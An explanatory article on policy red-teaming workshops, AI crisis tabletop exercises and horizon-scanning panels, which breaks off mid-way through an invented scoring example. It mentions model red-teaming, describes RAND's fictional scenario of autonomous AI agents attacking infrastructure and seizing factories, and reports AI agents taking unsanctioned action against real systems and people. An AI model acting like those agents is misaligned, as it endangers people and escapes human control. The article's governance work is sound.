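# Red-Teaming Workshops and Horizon-Scanning Panels in AI Governance

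## What are red-teaming workshops and horizon-scanning panels, and what is a governance gap?

Red-teaming workshops and horizon-scanning panels are expert meetings that governments, regulators and research institutes hold to find gaps in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). A governance gap is a rule, legal power, capacity, flow of information, line of responsibility or trigger for action that a government needs but does not have. In a red-teaming workshop, participants look for weaknesses in a plan, policy or system by criticising it, playing an adversary or acting out a crisis. In a horizon-scanning panel, experts collect, score and shortlist early signs of developments that policy has not yet addressed.

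### Three activities under one name

The term "red-teaming" was ambiguous before AI and is more so now. Among people who build AI systems, it usually means probing the system itself. The working definition in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) is structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation. For example, a tester might try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon. This kind of testing, called model red-teaming, produces a list of things the model does wrong.

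In an older sense of the term, described in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), a red team challenges an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions. Such a team might study a draft law on AI incident reporting, without needing an AI model, and ask how a company could comply with every clause and still report nothing.

The word also covers role-play. The handbook has a separate term, red cell, for a team that adopts the viewpoint of an adversary or another important party, and warns that people often confuse the two. A closely related method is the tabletop crisis exercise, in which participants take official roles and talk through their decisions in an invented crisis, receiving new information at the start of each turn. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three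 of these, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. At each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played Cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for cyberattacks. In the United States, the research institute RAND runs a series of exercises that simulate a top-level committee of the National Security Council.

Some writers call all of this red teaming. The US Defense Science Board, in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), counted surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates and independent advisory boards as red teams because an organisation sets up each of them to challenge itself. Micah Zenko's definition, which NDU Press quotes in its review of *Red Team*, covers simulations, vulnerability probes and alternative analysis, and the reviewer warns that this is broader than normal usage. Hicks, Guest and colleagues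 (2023), in *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks*, report that the AI community also uses the term loosely.

The looseness matters because a result from one activity is no evidence about the others. For example, a model can pass every test in a country where no official has the power to order a dangerous model off the market. Majumdar and colleagues complain that the AI industry has kept only the narrow activity of testing what companies have already built, although red-teaming was originally meant to question a project before anyone committed to it. They propose a wider kind of red-teaming that runs from a system's conception to its retirement. Even that starts from a product and its developer, whereas a policy workshop starts from the law or from the ministry that would have to respond.

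### From war games to the civil service

The colour in "red team" comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game of the early nineteenth-century Prussian army, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, RAND ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. From the early 1970s, the US Navy had a standing programme that looked for weaknesses the Soviet Union might exploit to threaten American missile submarines. The Defense Science Board admired that programme for its long life and independence, but the board's chairman wrote that the record of red teams across the Department of Defense was "mixed at best".

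Intelligence services came to the idea after a failure. On 6 October 1973, the day Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, American analysts were still writing that neither side seemed intent on starting a war. Three weeks later William Colby, the director of central intelligence, told Henry Kissinger that the analytical process needed an automatic challenge to the consensus. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) describes what followed. Colby's staff spent most of a year on a proposal and interviewed the managers who would have had to work with it, most of whom opposed it. Some thought that an official dissenter would take increasingly extreme positions, because everyone would know it was a role. One asked how a policymaker was supposed to use a dissent that the analysts themselves had no reason to believe. The proposal led to no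 new office or procedure, but Marchio credits the attempt with helping prepare for the Red Cell, which the CIA created after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to challenge analysis in this way. The managers' objections apply equally to any workshop that assigns someone to disagree.

Civil departments adopted red-teaming later. The Ministry of Defence wrote its 2021 handbook for civilian and military readers across government, and shifted the emphasis from formal red teams, which are slow to assemble, to quick techniques that any official can use. The handbook cites the Chilcot Inquiry, which found the planning for the Iraq war "wholly inadequate", and suggests that red-teaming could have produced a sounder analysis, though this can't be tested. By 2023 the ministry was sharing its methods with other departments, according to *Skills* (2023) on the Modern Civil Service blog.

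A second public inquiry, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, recommended red teaming outside defence. Its report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), has a section on red teams. It recommends that the Civil Service should regularly use external red teams to challenge the principles, evidence, policies and advice behind its preparations for large-scale emergencies (reproduced under the same title by Patient Safety Learning, 2024).

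### The search for early signs

Horizon scanning grew out of futures studies, and conservation scientists did much to turn it into a method through yearly scans for new threats to wildlife and ecosystems. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, describe it as a search for early signs of threats and opportunities that people recognise poorly or not at all. The first sign can be as slight as a scientific paper on a new technique or a tweet about a Tasmanian devil with a tumour on its face. Wintle and colleagues distinguish exploratory scanning, which looks for issues nobody has listed yet, from issue-centred scanning, which follows a known issue and collects further signs of whether it is emerging.

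Governments also took up horizon scanning. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures combines it with other methods. In January 2013, the chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed the government's horizon scanning. According to the UK Parliament's *Horizon scanning in Government departments* (2013), he concluded that the country had the resources for this work but needed better structures for directing it and using the results.

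A scanning panel considers which events deserve attention at all. Forecasting comes a step later, when a forecaster estimates the chance of a defined event, such as a cyberattack of a certain size before a certain date. In the conservation scans, experts score each issue on novelty, plausibility and potential impact, so the resulting shortlist is not a ranking by likelihood. A development that everyone already expects can score badly because it is not new, and one that the experts think fairly unlikely can score well if it would matter a great deal and nobody is preparing for it. Wintle and colleagues also report a criticism from Schultz that governments say they want policy based on evidence, while a scan deliberately looks for issues on which solid evidence does not yet exist. They add that choosing which issues to act on, and how, normally comes after the scan and requires other methods.

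*A guide to anticipation* (International Science Council, 2024) found that the most common scanning method in the peer-reviewed studies it examined was the Delphi or some variation on it. In a Delphi, experts answer a survey in rounds, and each expert sees the group's anonymous answers before answering again. The aim is usually to bring opinions closer together, but a variant called the policy Delphi is used to bring out options and disagreements instead.

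The Council's guide treats scanning and foresight as ways of thinking more than ten years ahead, a timescale that suits forests and fisheries much better than AI.

### Why policymakers use them for AI

AI capabilities change faster than laws do. People in the field call this the pacing problem, and it is the main reason they are interested in both kinds of meeting. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU), Tsinghua University dean Lan Xue calls the problem probably the greatest challenge to practical and effective governance. Chris Meserole, of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, criticizes the four to five years it took to develop an international standard on AI risk management. Several participants wanted global horizon scanning and shared early-warning systems in response.

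*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) offers firmer evidence than these conference opinions. It reviews the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of the European Union (EU) and nineteen countries, including Britain, Japan, Brazil and India. When its dataset closed in July 2026, Brazil's general AI bill had been before the legislature for more than three years. Much of the material dates from 2023 to 2026, and its drafters had considerably less capable models in mind than those now in use. Also in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

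A legislature that waits for a long record of harm may write rules for models that companies have already replaced. Exercises and scans let officials look for missing rules earlier, but with evidence that is invented or incomplete. Rich Girven, whose RAND team ran its AI crisis scenarios 52 times in one year, asks whether human institutions can learn faster than the technologies they build.

Much of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so some legislators use the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. A 2025 California law sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, though the developer may try to rebut this. South Korea also uses 10²⁶ but adds two conditions.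 A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore presumed to fall into the EU's strictest class for such models but is outside Korea's class.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers fixed by training, and run the model on their own machines. Once copies circulate, the developer cannot recall them or see how people use them, so a rule that relies on the developer to cut off a dangerous user cannot work.

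### Six kinds of governance gap

Sorting gaps by what is missing is useful because different gaps need different remedies. A parliament can pass a missing rule, but it cannot fix a shortage of engineers simply by passing a law. Most of the examples below come from Schwab and colleagues, who recorded missing provisions as carefully as existing ones.

- No rule. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents, though France and Germany receive one through EU law.
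- No legal power. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to submit. It has no statutory mandate and cannot compel a company to change a model, whatever the tests show.
- No technical capacity. A regulator may be entitled to see a developer's safety tests and have nobody able to check them. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) gives a precedent from banking: under the Basel II rules banks had to disclose their internal risk models, and supervisors lacked the skill to judge whether the models worked. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) separates shortages of infrastructure from shortages of talent, and a regulator can suffer from either.
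- No information. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the result with a named authority. This does little harm where an authority made the assessment itself, and a good deal where a company did.
- No agreed owner. If the same fault turns up in several companies' models, no body in any of the twenty jurisdictions has the job of putting the reports together. The problem exists inside single organisations too: *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) treats incidents that nobody can attribute to a responsible unit as a failure of accountability, which then keeps the right emergency procedures from starting.
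- No trigger. Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions on AI uses, capabilities or outcomes. Not one defines a level of capability at which it takes effect.

A single case can belong under several of these. Many countries route AI incidents through reporting duties that they wrote for banks or for data protection. These countries have a rule and an authority with powers, but they lack a trigger, because an AI failure that involves no leaked personal data, service outage or suspicious payment may create no duty to report, however serious it is. The British institute has the opposite problem to the Basel supervisors, since it has the skill but lacks the power.

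The harder part of the definition is "needs", because a missing provision is not always a gap. India's guidelines propose an incident database that deliberately carries no penalties, so that companies will report without fear. Schwab and colleagues therefore read the missing penalty as a design choice. They also discuss the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that countries without their own frontier developers should concentrate on how people deploy AI. Someone who agrees with Leicht will not count the lack of a duty on foreign developers as a gap.

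Practice can also fill gaps in the written rules. Only 22 per cent of the provisions in the mapping are in binding law, and none of Japan's are. But a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Schwab and colleagues concede that their method, which records legal form, could not have detected this without the interview.

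## How does a red-teaming workshop work in a policy setting?

The research institute RAND has published a fairly full account of how it runs its AI crisis exercises, so they make a good standard case. Each exercise, in a format RAND calls "Day After", is a two-hour tabletop session for ten to sixteen people, who need no preparation. Participants usually play the cabinet-level Principals Committee of the US National Security Council and deal with an AI emergency in two turns. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency, over two months beginning in spring 2025.

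### From the question to the scenario

A workshop needs a sponsor. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook, the sponsor sets the "exam question", limits the scope, gives the team the authority to do its work, and must be ready to act on the answer. RAND started the Robot Insurgency exercises on its own initiative and paid for them from its income and donations, so no department had promised to act on the results.

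RAND's series is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. Smith and colleagues expect the US government to make AGI policy mostly in reaction to crises rather than in advance. They therefore ask players what officials would find hard to judge in a crisis, which capabilities officials would wish for, and which playbooks (ready-made response plans) should already exist, rather than asking them to design a good AGI policy. These questions are useful for finding missing emergency plans, but they are much less likely to reveal a slow problem, such as a weak liability law that lets harm build up for years without ever causing a crisis that forces a committee to meet.

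In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

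RAND sets its crises 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that politics, foreign relations and technical weak points are much as they are today. The players then have to work with the agencies and powers that exist, so they notice when one is missing. If the crisis were set in 2040, they could assume that someone had fixed the problem.

A good second turn changes the kind of problem players face. In the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran with the same method, ministers could at first pressure the developer of FlowGPT, the fictional model that criminals were misusing. The second turn removed that leverage by introducing an open-weight competitor with equal capabilities and few safeguards.

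*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) offers a systematic way to vary such scenarios along six axes, each with two poles. For a cyber crisis, it uses three of them: whether access to the capability is concentrated or diffuse, whether someone intends the outcome, and whether a human approves the decisive action or the AI carries it out alone. These give eight combinations. The European exercises kept criminal intent constant and moved from concentrated towards diffuse access between turns. An organiser who maps past exercises on these axes can see which combinations nobody has tried.

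Organisers can also use AI to help write the material. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) reports that AI assistants were useful for rewriting emails in a character's voice, producing variants of the new information that players receive, and spotting gaps in the planned milestones. The assistants did not replace human judgment on decisions that require knowing the trainees and what they should learn.

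### Recruiting and assigning roles

RAND schedules a run for a date when it can count on at least ten people with different professional backgrounds. For Robot Insurgency, the team first looked for current and former officials whose offices dealt with AI policy. It then extended the search to agencies with large national security responsibilities and followed up on recommendations. It mixed technical experts with people who had no technical training because a real committee would include both.

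Of the fifty places across the four runs, seventeen went to current or former government officials and thirty-three to analysts from RAND and other research organisations. In one run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. The wishes RAND recorded therefore largely reflect what analysts think senior officials would want. The fourth run came closest to a real committee, with three current or former principals, eight current or former government staff and no analysts.

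These groups are larger than the four to eight people, and ideally six, that the Ministry of Defence recommends for a red team. It says smaller teams lack variety and individuals contribute less in larger ones. RAND presumably accepts this drawback because a cabinet-level committee has many seats to fill. The ministry also wants a team to include both experts on the subject and good analytical thinkers who don't know the subject at all and may question what the experts take for granted.

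In the Robot Insurgency runs, the facilitator played the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting. The other players were to represent the interests and responsibilities of their assigned offices, such as Treasury Secretary, without imitating any past or present holder of the post. In other RAND exercises, the players have no assigned offices and speak from their own experience.

### The two turns

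Each turn opens with a briefing by an expert on the subject, and the players can ask questions about the events. The facilitator then takes them through their objectives, the options and the likely consequences. The players discuss courses of action prepared by fictional staff and have to recommend a response to the President. This requirement makes the discussion more specific. For example, a player who wants to isolate a data centre soon has to ask who could order it.

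At the end of the second turn, the facilitator asks the players to reconsider their first decisions given what they now know. Some groups also backcast, which means they take the crisis as given and ask what somebody could have done earlier to prevent or soften it. This moves the discussion from emergency response to ordinary policy, where measures that seemed obvious during the crisis can seem less attractive. In two of the Robot Insurgency runs, the players used backcasting to discuss building shutdown switches into networked products, and raised concerns about security and civil rights.

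### From notes to findings

A dedicated notetaker records both the needs players state and those they only imply. RAND analysts who watched the exercises then sort the notes from several runs into key issues, capabilities and playbooks.

In every run, for example, players wanted to switch off machines that the attacker might control. The analysts listed a key issue, a capability and a playbook on this topic. The key issue was what options exist for shutting down particular systems without shutting down all of them. The capability was targeted shutdown in cooperation with the companies that build and operate the machines, and the playbook was for carrying out such shutdowns without catastrophic effects on residents. A key issue requires research or intelligence, a capability requires investment, and a playbook requires someone to write the plan.

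The categories are rough. A "capability" can mean the technical means to shut a system down or the legal power to order it, and gaps in the two need different remedies. The sorting also depends on the analysts' judgment. Smith and colleagues often report how many of the four runs a point came up in, but they give no rule for deciding when a remark implies a need, so another team might produce a different list from the same notes.

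The process can continue after the organisers write up the workshop in an after-action report. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players start with some of what earlier players wished for, such as the ability to trace the attack quickly. These runs would help test whether such additions change players' decisions. If players who can trace the attack quickly still make the same decisions, the case for paying for that ability is weaker. The organisers would have to keep everything else the same to make this comparison, and RAND made small changes to the scenario even between the first four runs.

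Reporting is more delicate when a red team has examined someone else's plan. The Ministry of Defence expects the team's findings to reach the people who wrote the plan, and asks for conclusions that are fair, constructive and impersonal but do not avoid hard truths.

Organisations can do all this with much less effort. *Test your scenario*, a guide on an Australian government website, is for any organisation that uses AI tools or plans to. Staff download a facilitator guide and slides, pick a scenario in which something goes wrong, discuss what they would do, and agree on what to change. They need no technical knowledge. The people who find the gaps also have to fix them, so the fixes don't depend on someone else reading a report, but there may be no outsider to challenge their conclusions.

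### The violet teaming pilot

A crisis exercise starts after a technology has gone wrong, but a workshop can also examine a technology that nobody has built yet. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot of this kind, organised by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Texas A&M University, with one independent researcher. Violet teaming, named for the mix of red and blue, combines a red team's search for weaknesses with a blue team's work on remedies, and also considers the people and institutions around the technology. Titus and Russell proposed the idea in 2023, and Batalis and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to put it into practice.

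The pilot was about AI for a particular kind of disease surveillance, in which laboratories continuously test samples from people and the environment for any organism that might cause disease, instead of checking for a fixed list. Participants worked in groups of four or five through three linked sessions, each with about an hour of discussion:

- Useful capability. The group advised the US Department of Defense on which AI capabilities would improve its surveillance most.
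- Misuse. The same people played a well-funded group that wanted to cause harm with a biological agent, and decided whether the capability from the first session was worth acquiring.
- Implementation. They became government officials who had to bring the capability into use, deal with the misuse they had just found, and cope with limits on resources, infrastructure and policy.

The organisers tried to give every group at least one person from each of four fields: research on disease surveillance, development of the technology, management of government programmes or policy, and security. Moderators from the organising committee led the groups and took notes.

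The main idea was to follow one capability through all three sessions, and Batalis and colleagues think this affected how people behaved. Participants knew from the start that they would be able to fix the problems they exposed, and the organisers found that this made them more candid about misuse. Starting with the benefits also gave them a reason to look for remedies instead of rejecting the technology as soon as they saw a danger.

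Much of the public debate at the time was about people using AI to design more dangerous pathogens. The groups playing attackers found that the capabilities they were considering helped little with that and made their plans more complicated than simpler methods would have. They thought an attack on the surveillance system itself was more realistic, for example one that created false alarms to distract officials or make them stop trusting the system.

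The other two notable results concern institutions. Policy experts pointed out that one promising proposal needed legal powers that the agency in the scenario did not have, and the group revised it. The group had found a governance gap of the "no legal power" kind before anyone had spent money on the system. Another group considered an intruder who makes the system display a false laboratory result. Better cybersecurity would make this less likely but could not rule it out, so the group proposed that officials telephone the laboratory to confirm any result with serious consequences.

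The pilot showed that experts from four fields can produce specific proposals in this format. In several cases, the organisers saw a later session lead participants to revise an earlier idea. It is much less clear whether the format caused these results, because the pilot had no comparison group. Someone who has managed federal programmes might have noticed the missing legal power in any ordinary meeting. The people who judged the outputs to be of high quality had also designed the workshop. The misuse result is also weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do with a tool in a year, since it comes from a few people who found no good use for it in an hour.

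Batalis and colleagues do not present their observations as a systematic evaluation, and they ask for evidence from other settings. A better test would be to give the same scenario and mix of experts to groups that discuss benefits, misuse and implementation in separate meetings, then have outsiders rate the proposals without knowing which format produced them.

### How tight should the scenario be?

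Batalis and colleagues left some details of the misuse session open. Groups sometimes spent time arguing about what to focus on, but these open discussions also produced the most valuable ideas. The organisers concluded that open scenarios suit a search for new ideas, while tightly defined ones are better for testing a particular technology or plan and make it easier to compare groups. Some of the loss of focus occurred because participants lacked shared basic knowledge of each other's fields. Better background material would help without narrowing the scenario.

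Robot Insurgency describes the same attack and the same deaths to every group, but in the first turn it does not reveal who did it. This seems a sensible compromise for exercises on governance gaps, because players do not waste time arguing about the facts of the story but still have to decide for themselves what they most need to know.

### Role-play or criticism of a document?

A red team can work without role-play when the sponsor has a text and wants to know what is wrong with it. Of the several techniques for this in the Ministry of Defence handbook, the "assumptions review" is the most useful for a draft law. The red team first marks the assumptions stated in the text, then looks for unstated ones, which often lie behind words such as "typically" or "generally". For each assumption, the team asks how confident it is, what evidence supports that confidence, whether the assumption is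 valid only for a limited time, and what circumstances would make it false.

Suppose a ministry has drafted a rule requiring AI developers to report serious misuse of their models within three days. The rule relies on developers being able to see how people use their models. They often can when customers reach a model through the developer's own servers, but not when the model is open-weight, so the rule would produce few reports about open-weight models. A red team could find this problem in an afternoon by reading through the draft.

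The handbook's "outside-in" technique looks at a plan's surroundings. The team summarises the plan, lists outside factors under standard headings (political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental, or PESTLE), and picks out the critical ones. In devil's advocacy, a person argues that the plan will fail and gives reasons. The ministry prefers someone who had little part in writing the plan, and suggests rotating the job. It also warns that if nobody takes the objections seriously, the exercise can increase confidence in a bad plan, because people will believe that someone has tested it.

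A few people can criticise a document clause by clause, but only if the document already exists. Role-play can reveal that no plan exists, or that two departments each expect the other to act. It is also more expensive, and its results depend heavily on the story the organisers choose. The two methods can be used in sequence. Smith and colleagues suggest that players in future exercises could receive ready-written playbooks and criticise them, so that the simulated crisis would test the playbooks.

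### A one-off meeting or a standing team?

The Ministry of Defence would ideally form a red team for a single project, so that it can choose members who know the subject and have no stake in the plan. But a team of outsiders takes time to set up. The ministry also warns that planners may resent the team or dismiss it as ignorant, and that an unscrupulous sponsor can use it for a "hatchet job" on a plan the sponsor already wanted to kill.

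A standing team avoids the delay and can build a reputation. Britain's defence ministry also has one, although its handbook favours other arrangements. The Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge gives the defence secretary independent advice, according to Modern Civil Service. A permanent team may slowly adopt the views of the department that pays it, although the US Navy's submarine programme kept its independence.

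RAND's series falls between the two, keeping the same organisers, format and scenarios but using different players. This is useful for AI because the organisers can repeat an exercise with new facts as the technology changes, without designing a new method.

### Can language models stand in for the participants?

Senior officials have little time, so researchers have tried replacing them with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes an early system, Snow Globe, in which models can write the scenario, play the roles, moderate the game and analyse the result. In one demonstration, a single simulated player finished an existing tabletop exercise about AI incidents in under a minute, while a small group of people needs twenty minutes or more. At that speed, an organiser can run a scenario hundreds of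 times.

It matters more whether simulated players behave like people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions that groups of US students had received in four crisis simulations. Depending on the model, the choices matched the students' in about 25 to 54 per cent of cases in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Part of this drop may be because the wildfire simulation, which had the highest agreement, had only one round. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation and stability and did little adversarial reasoning, which is a drawback because red-teaming depends on someone thinking like an opponent. Agreement with the students is an imperfect measure, however, because a model that disagreed with them may have made the better choice.

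Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a much larger human sample in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. They simulated 771 groups from earlier experiments on foreign-policy decisions, which tested, for example, whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. Some groups decided as equals and others advised a leader. In five of six comparisons, the change in wording or circumstances shifted simulated and human groups in the same direction. But on two of the three tasks, the simulated members disagreed with each other less than the human members did. This is a serious defect for a policy workshop, because Smith and colleagues found many of their key issues where players disagreed, and a simulated committee that agrees too easily would reveal fewer of them.

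*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could predict which of 34 kinds of stakeholder, such as chipmakers or AI developers, a real AI policy would affect, and whether it would help or harm them. A single model that considered all the stakeholders at once did better than a set of models playing one stakeholder each, and letting those models talk to each other did not consistently improve the results.

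Le and colleagues also replayed 121 cases in which one simulated player had accepted another's proposal. Players took the proposed action in 5.8 per cent of cases without the proposal, 35.5 per cent with the full persuasive pitch, and 40.5 per cent when the prompt merely named the action as an option. The argument seems to have added nothing beyond naming the action. An organiser who gives simulated players a list of possible actions therefore strongly influences what they do.

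These results partly reflect old models. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o for their groups, and Le and colleagues included GPT-3.5 in their comparison. Both models are far behind the best systems of late 2026. Newer models may play better, but researchers would still have to show this, and they often skip that step. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 studies with simulated people, 15 of which checked only whether the behaviour looked plausible.

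The best example of practical use is a simulation of a university graduation ceremony with 13,000 simulated people, described in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025). The researchers built it while working with the campus emergency team for over a year. The team used it to improve volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure planning, and did not treat it as a forecast. Li and colleagues found that officials engaged with the simulation only when they could check the parts they cared about against reality, and they advise starting with scenarios that allow this. Such checks are harder for a scenario like a rogue AI agent taking over factories because, unlike an annual graduation, there is no record of it happening.

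For AI crises, simulated players are most useful before the real workshop, when an organiser wants to find holes in a scenario or choose between several versions of it. Zhu and colleagues similarly recommend using models to screen ideas for experiments and people to test the promising ones. Hogan and Brennen consider the players' learning the chief benefit of having humans play, and even a perfect simulation would lose that.

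## How does a horizon-scanning panel work?

Members of a horizon-scanning panel start with a broad subject and whatever each of them has noticed at work, rather than a crisis to act out or a draft law to criticise. They have to finish with a list short enough for an official to read. If they only met and talked, common biases would distort that list. *Who to Trust?* (Hemming and Burgman, 2018) describes experts who stay close to the first information they receive (anchoring), look for evidence that confirms what they already believe (confirmation bias), or follow the consensus around them (groupthink). Most steps in a scan are meant to weaken one of these biases.

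The best-documented scan is the yearly one for wildlife conservation, which the Cambridge zoologist William Sutherland and his colleagues have run since 2009. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes the seventeenth round. Wintle and colleagues, including Sutherland, list the stages that such scans share: scoping, gathering, sorting, scoring, discussion, rescoring, use and evaluation. Their account is therefore by people who use the method and believe in it.

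### Scope and membership

The organisers first settle the guiding question, the breadth of the field, the region, how many years ahead to look, who should take part and who will use the result. A short trial can show whether the question is workable. The US Forest Service started with "natural resources and the environment", found in a trial that this was far too broad, and narrowed it to forests. "AI" would probably also be too broad. Many organisers also list the forces of change under political, economic, social, technological and environmental headings (PESTLE without the legal heading). This helps to stop a panel of engineers from looking only at technology.

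The scope also determines what the list leaves out. For the 2026 scan, participants submitted six issues about governments redirecting money away from conservation and foreign aid. The organisers removed all six because the cuts were already happening and widely discussed in the field. An official who read the published list as a ranking of conservation's biggest problems would therefore miss the funding cuts, which are one of them.

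No scoring rule can add an issue that nobody on the panel has come across. Wintle and colleagues recommend recruiting people who think differently, using varied backgrounds as a rough substitute because organisers can't measure ways of thinking directly. They warn that scholars tend to be over-represented when researchers run the scan. The 2026 panel had 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers, who consulted an estimated 700 other people. The organisers reported only that "more than 10 per cent" of those contacts came from outside the rich countries, so the consultation was broad but geographically uneven.

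Sutherland and Ockendon admit in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that they struggled to find people who understood new technologies well. The organisers of an AI governance panel would probably find it easy to recruit people who follow new models, but harder to recruit someone who knows insolvency law or how a hospital buys software.

### Gathering and sorting

Each participant in the conservation scan spends months reading papers and reports, going to conferences and asking colleagues, then submits two to five issues. Participants search separately so that one person's early suggestion does not anchor the others. People can find things that search engines will not, such as unpublished research, but they search slowly and unsystematically, and they tend to look where they have looked before.

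According to Sutherland and Ockendon, specific issues such as lionfish invading the Atlantic do best, while vague questions that many people have already heard of are hard to respond to. The equivalent for AI would be to submit a particular kind of failure in a particular kind of contract instead of "AI and the economy".

The organisers then sort the material. In large scans, staff tag each item by relevance, credibility and type of source, and group items that point to the same development. Checking the sources guards against rumours and fake news, and grouping shows when several weak reports from different fields belong together. The conservation scan needs less sorting. Participants submitted 96 issues for 2026, and the organisers removed the six on funding and merged two pairs of near-duplicates, which left 88. Without merging, two versions of one issue could split its support and both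 miss the shortlist.

### Scoring in private

Every participant scores every issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact, without seeing anyone else's scores, to guard against groupthink. Because people get tired and careless towards the end of a long list, the organisers randomly give each participant one of three versions of the list, each in a different order. They then convert each person's scores to ranks, so that someone who scores everything between 800 and 1,000 has no more influence than someone who rarely goes above 500.

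Wintle and colleagues find that participants drift towards important but well-known issues even when the aim is novelty. In the conservation scan, participants therefore report whether they had heard of each issue, and an issue counts as too well known if more than 55 per cent had. Three issues exceeded this threshold in the scan for 2026. However, participants could argue for keeping a well-known issue, or for bringing back one ranked below 37th, if they thought it significant enough. They saved one issue, and 35 went forward to the workshop.

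### Discussion and the second score

Before the workshop, each participant investigates four or five issues that somebody else submitted. Wintle and colleagues explain that organisers usually assign an issue to non-specialists, hoping they will have fewer preconceptions; the specialists will speak up in the discussion anyway. Two or three people with no stake in an issue's success therefore check it, which is the main protection against confirmation bias. The organisers also don't reveal who proposed each issue, so that participants can call an idea stale without insulting the person who submitted it.

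In September 2025, 23 participants met in person and three joined online. They discussed each issue, including whether it was new or an old one repackaged, and scored it privately immediately afterwards. The organisers converted the scores to ranks only at the end of the workshop, then revealed the fifteen issues with the best median rank. A journal published the list four months later, in January 2026, which would be a long delay for a panel on AI.

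The process runs on a small budget. In 2019, Sutherland and Ockendon put the annual total at £9,000 and said they often spent less. Over ten years, one public research council had paid about £60,000 and received ten journal papers, some related ones, and material for its own planning. The budget presumably leaves out the largest cost, the working time of two dozen experts.

### Using and checking the list

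Wintle and colleagues want participants to judge an issue on questions such as how likely it is to pass some threshold by a given date. They would leave its importance to a later meeting with the officials or organisations that would have to act, because importance depends on values and scoring it would let participants' political priorities be taken for expert assessments.

Antarctic researchers collected about 1,000 questions for future research, and 75 representatives cut them to 80 at a workshop. At a separate meeting, 60 experts then considered the technology, transport and money needed to answer them. Several conservation scans kept a larger share, around 10 to 30 per cent of what participants submitted. Wintle and colleagues suggest that a busy policymaker may have time for only 15 to 20 half-page summaries.

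Evaluation is the stage organisers most often skip. Without it, they may remember only the successes. A proper evaluation would also count developments that became important but weren't on any list. Sutherland's group, unusually, went back after ten years to see what had become of its first fifteen issues.

### A worked example

The following panel is invented. Five panellists, A to E, consider four issues in AI governance:

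- Insurance. Insurers stop covering harm that AI systems cause.
- Shared model. A regulator and the companies it supervises rely on the same AI model, so they miss the same errors.
- Used chips. Data centres sell their old AI chips to buyers whom nobody records.
- Orphaned agents. AI agents go on signing contracts and making payments after the company that ran them has closed.

The table gives each panellist's first score, with the rank it produces in brackets.

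| Issue | A | B | C | D | E | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 800 (1) | 850 (1) | 750 (1) | 600 (2) | 500 (2) | 1 |
| Shared model | 700 (2) | 650 (2) | 600 (3) | 750 (1) | 400 (3) | 2 |
| Used chips | 600 (3) | 500 (3) | 700 (2) | 500 (3) | 300 (4) | 3 |
| Orphaned agents | 200 (4) | 300 (4) | 250 (4) | 400 (4) | 990 (1) | 4 |

An issue's median rank is the middle of its five ranks, in order from lowest to highest. The ranks for insurance are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, so its median is 1.

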